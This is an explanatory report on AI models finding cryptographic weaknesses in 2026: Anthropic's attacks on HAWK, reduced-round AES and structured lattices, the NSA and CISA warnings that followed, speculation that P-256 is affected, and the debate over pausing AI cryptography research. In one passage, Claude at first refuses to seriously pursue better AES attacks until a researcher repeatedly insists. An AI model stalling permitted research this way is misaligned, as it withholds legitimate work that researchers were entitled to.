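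The symmetry cuts HAWK's effective key length roughly in half. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Attacking larger keys was still impractical, and doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but HAWK would have lost much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it with working code on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com later reported.

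The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher. It works on only seven of the ten rounds in AES-128. Cryptographers often study shortened versions to see how much security margin a cipher has. The attacker stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks them up instead of recalculating them. The best earlier attack had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some other improvements the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

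The attack is still useless in practice because the attacker would have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take 1.3 million years at a billion billion messages a second.

Outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a small key. They have to check the AES attack by working through the argument, because nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed almost a month to convince themselves it was correct.

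Anthropic also mentioned attacks it had not finished checking. One recovers keys from a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, reduced from 24 rounds to 13. It takes under an hour on a desktop computer. This was a mild case of announcement without release, since the attack did not affect the full cipher and Anthropic planned to publish the details.

### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US post-quantum standards, also rely on lattices. On 16 November Anthropic sent new results about lattice cryptography to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic's papers and the panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November.

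One of the underlying problems is called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Then 3*x* + 7*y* gives 7, and 4*x* + *y* gives 13. Anyone who sees those two results can recover the secret with school algebra. But if the owner publishes 8 and 12 instead, each wrong by one, the same algebra gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 8. With hundreds of unknowns, no published method can correct for the errors in a practical amount of time.

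The US standards keep keys small by using a structured version of the problem, in which a few numbers generate all the others. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. At the sizes people use, the algorithm would still take vastly longer than the older attacks. The table uses invented formulas to show how both can be true.

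| Size of problem, *n* | Older attack, 2^(*n*/4) steps | New attack, 2^((log₂ *n*)³) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

In this example the new attack becomes the faster one only at sizes where nobody could run either.

The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, but couldn't say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the largest keys each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Keegan Ryan, who had forged Google's proof in April, agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the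 papers do not break lattice cryptography.

The Record reported that a computer had checked the proofs in the Lean language, so outsiders could check this work better than most. The reviewers were commenting on something everyone could read, unlike the panel that reviewed Skipjack.

Matishak and Martin describe a backlash against the publicity from security specialists, who pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from practical use. Two days later the US government issued a warning about a different discovery, and at first it was unclear whether officials meant the lattice papers.

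### The pauses before the warning

Most of what the public knows about the preceding weeks comes from anonymous sources. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) names no source for its account. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reprints a Reuters report of 6 December that relies on two anonymous people. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a similarly sourced *New York Times* report. The security blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes an article in The Information about OpenAI.

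| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies discuss their progress privately with the government | Axios, no named source |
| Since October | Anthropic pauses AI research on cryptography | Reuters, one anonymous source |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Reuters, anonymous sources |
| By 30 November | OpenAI tells researchers to avoid problems that might break cryptography | The Information |
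| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Anthropic and the review group |
| 2 December | US agencies publish two warnings, and eight technology companies support them | Official statements |
| 3 December | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Anonymous sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the weaknesses | Joint statement |
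| 6 December | Reuters describes proposed NSA rules, and Axios reports that the government has held back models | No named source for either |

Axios reports that the companies told the NSA they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the government then asked them to pause. Reuters' sources say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused, but VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether all of them did.

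According to The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, warned staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He told them to be careful with factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. Those topics cover most of the mathematics behind public-key cryptography, so the list does little to help a rival find the target.

The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities and describe the testing in the present tense. Some testing may have continued, or the companies may have preferred not to discuss the NSA's request.

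### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these, together with quantum computers, posed a significant threat. The same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a milder statement for a wider audience, saying the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

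Both statements can be true, because a discovery may endanger secrets that have to last for decades without putting anyone's bank account at risk this month. The wording also allows for a threat that is immediate but not widespread. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the attack might be barely practical and too expensive for all but a few organizations.

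Comments by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the confusion. He confirmed that officials had briefed his company. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

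*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had called for a measured approach. Later that week The Record reported that the NCSC had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. US officials had briefed the centre, which also saw no immediate threat. The confirmation was useful support from outside the United States, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of the NSA's closest partners, and did not publish any evidence either.

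The companies' statement on 5 December was partly meant to calm people. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the White House circulated it with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An unnamed official assured them that people did not need to hoard food.

### What a rival can learn

The table sets out what the companies and the US agencies have disclosed about the weaknesses.

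| Question | Official answer by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes, and researchers at two companies found them separately |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet |
| How did the companies find them? | By testing unreleased models in recent months |
| What is unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How urgent is the threat? | Not immediate for the public |
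| Which algorithms are affected? | Not disclosed |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not disclosed |
| How much weaker is the cryptography, and what would an attack cost? | Not disclosed |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
| What are the methods and exact discovery dates? | Deliberately withheld |

Two companies succeeded separately, which is probably the most useful fact for a rival. It suggests that success takes only a strong general model and enough computing power, not an insight that only one team had.

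A rival can also use what Anthropic published in July. Claude at first refused to look seriously for better attacks on AES because it believed none existed. Anthropic's researcher had to keep telling it to aim for something new, and Anthropic published those instructions. A rival can now truthfully tell its own model that a weakness exists, so Bostrom's idea hazard may apply to AI models as well as people.

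Anthropic had already published attacks that nobody could use against a working system, since HAWK was not in use and the lattice attack would take far too long. Readers could reasonably infer from the decision to withhold the December method that it was closer to being usable.

### Guessing the target

Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda concluded that the target was probably 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519. The NSA had told organizations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Its examples included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but they did not include RSA. The NSA also named pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda thought the attack ran on ordinary computers because the NSA had not mentioned sudden progress in building quantum ones.

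The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA could have written much the same list if nobody had discovered anything. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade earlier. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is insecure.

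This explanation fits less well with a footnote in which the NSA accepted 2048-bit RSA keys where older systems need them. By the usual estimates, such a key is only as strong as a 112-bit symmetric key, while P-256 matches a 128-bit one. If the NSA trusted those estimates, P-256 would have been the better fallback, but it may have been thinking of old equipment that supports only RSA.

Rumours then pointed the same way. Schneier wrote on 3 December that a source he called reliable but did not name had told him P-256 was broken. The *Financial Times* reported that 2048-bit RSA was not broken. By 5 December Cook (2026) was asking, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. In about three days, outsiders had gone from a warning that named no target to one widely shared guess. They still had no method, and the guess could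 be wrong.

Schneier reminded readers that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from other people. They call a system broken if an attack on it is clearly faster than it should be, even if the attack needs too much computation to run. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, the same number as trying every 128-bit key. At a billion billion steps a second, an attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years, one with 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks, and one with 2⁶⁴ would take 18 seconds. All three would count as breaks, but only the 2⁸⁰ and 2⁶⁴ attacks would endanger anyone soon.

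The amount of computation needed to break a key also depends on what the attack requires. int08h asks whether the public key alone is enough, or whether the attacker also needs many signatures from one device or an enormous table that only has to be calculated once. With such a table, breaking the first key could take an extreme amount of computation and breaking later ones very little, as with the two shared prime numbers in the Logjam attack.

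Nobody outside the small group with access can check any of this. Outsiders could challenge the companies to recover a fresh key, but that test would work only if the attack were practical, and it would reveal which system the attack breaks. A zero-knowledge proof like Google's might help in principle, but the claim it supports would also have to name the system.

For now, readers have to judge the credibility of those vouching for the discovery. Two competing companies, two governments and Cloudflare have all said or implied that it is real. Some of them could suffer badly if it turned out to be false, so their statements are more credible than one company's claim about its own model. But they may all be relying on the same few experts.

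### Effects in the first week

The warnings led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring their own migration forward to the first half of 2027 and to promise to finish critical systems earlier. Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, had also sped up their plans. According to int08h, Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, little more than three months after the warning. Browser makers can force this change on website owners, who might otherwise put it off for years, as many did with MD5.

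The migration had already begun, so only part of it is due to the warnings. In June, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) had instructed federal agencies to carry out a presidential order to speed up the migration. According to Matishak and Martin, the order's deadlines for the most important systems were 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

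Replacing signatures may take longer than replacing encryption. If two computers agree on a key with ML-KEM, their new messages are safe from an attack on elliptic curves. But a forger needs only one vulnerable key that a system still trusts, so, as Valsorda points out, identity checks are secure only once the system rejects all vulnerable keys.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian worries that organizations will upgrade too hastily. He compares the likely rush to the repair of computer clocks before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Careless upgrades can take important systems offline, and organizations that don't know which algorithm is affected can't tell which system to upgrade first. Naming the algorithm would let them concentrate on it, though attackers could then do the same.

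*Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, and Caputo and colleagues report that shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin's owners had reason to be nervous, since it relies on 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures and nobody can order its users to switch. But its price is a poor measure of the threat, because investors had to react to the lattice papers, the NSA's advisory and a rumour about a famous problem in computer science within a few days, and they knew no more than anyone else about what the AI companies had found.

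Specialists were mostly calmer. Those quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Its rarity probably made people take it more seriously than another warning from an AI company. Johnson (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*) blames the lack of details for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks had only days or weeks left.

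### Whether to restrict the research

Reuters' two sources say the NSA has drafted rules and shown them to AI companies. Under the draft, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA would see any significant codebreaking result first, and the companies would have to limit what their customers could do with commercial models. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

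The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work on breaking encryption. A pause would limit what there is to steal and give defenders time to deal with the first discovery before they face another.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause in California delays a Chinese laboratory only if that laboratory depends on stolen or published American work. If it does, officials could argue that the delay is valuable even if the discoveries are inevitable. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography,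 Anthropic has already lost about two-thirds of the time it had to find the next weakness before a Chinese rival.

Defenders also lose early warnings like the lattice papers, which concerned the mathematics behind the standards they are now hurrying to adopt. If the best models stop examining those standards, organizations will spend years installing cryptography that has had less scrutiny than it could have. Which risk is greater depends mostly on how well the companies can protect their results, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

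Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Researchers in Israel ended the secrecy around differential cryptanalysis only after about 16 years. Defenders now need only a few years, so a secret could still be useful if it lasted that long. But two American companies have already found weaknesses separately, so rediscovery may now take months.

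Soghoian also doubts that the NSA alone should decide what to keep secret. If the agency already knew of the weaknesses, an earlier warning could have prevented the present rush. The government has a formal process for deciding when to disclose software flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks.

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA already knew of the attack. He notes that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, and he suggests that it has spoken up now only because AI can find the same weakness. Unexplained NSA decisions have reflected secret knowledge before, as with the tables in DES. But an agency might also prefer larger curves for their greater margin of safety. The NCSC's description of the discovery as new counts slightly against Wang's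 theory, though the NCSC is a partner of the NSA and would be unlikely to say otherwise.

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". A company that leaves this decision to the government also takes less of the blame if it goes wrong. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in the decision, but does not say that companies should make it alone. His position would be compatible with much of what Altman said.

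Clayton said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security and to America's commercial leadership. The proposed rules could damage that leadership if they stopped foreign researchers from working on the subject. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give their work to American staff.

### What the requests rest on

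The NSA has clear authority to set cryptographic rules for national security systems, and it issued its 2 December advisory under that authority, which does not extend to research at private companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be binding, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. Security clearances normally apply to people who do sensitive work for the government, and officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

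Existing laws would cover only part of what the NSA reportedly wants. Secrecy orders apply to people who file for patents, and the companies don't need to patent an attack. The Commerce Department's export controls might limit what a company tells its foreign employees, but they don't give the NSA a general power to stop research. A rule requiring permission to do or publish mathematics would also face the free-speech objections that courts took seriously in the 1990s. Clayton referred to commitments the companies had made in a "White House Accord", but no official has publicly named the accord as the basis for the pauses.

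The companies may therefore be legally free to refuse, but in practice they depend on the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports, again without naming a source, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, a company that refused a request about cryptography would have reason to worry about its next release. Xerox was in a similar position in 1989, when it reportedly held back Merkle's paper to protect its sales to the NSA.

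The voluntary scheme of 1981 was much milder than the requests of 2026, because researchers could publish no matter what the NSA replied and could ask a committee for a second opinion. The 2026 requests reportedly stop research before there is anything to review, and the companies have no known way to appeal. The public could read and criticize the 1981 scheme before it began, but learned of the recent pauses from leaks.

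Of the proposed rules, giving the NSA a first look at new results is closest to the old arrangement. If companies could still publish after a short delay, it might work about as well as the earlier reviews did. Requiring clearances would be much more restrictive, because people without them could not do the work at all. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could even lose access to their own results if the government classified them.
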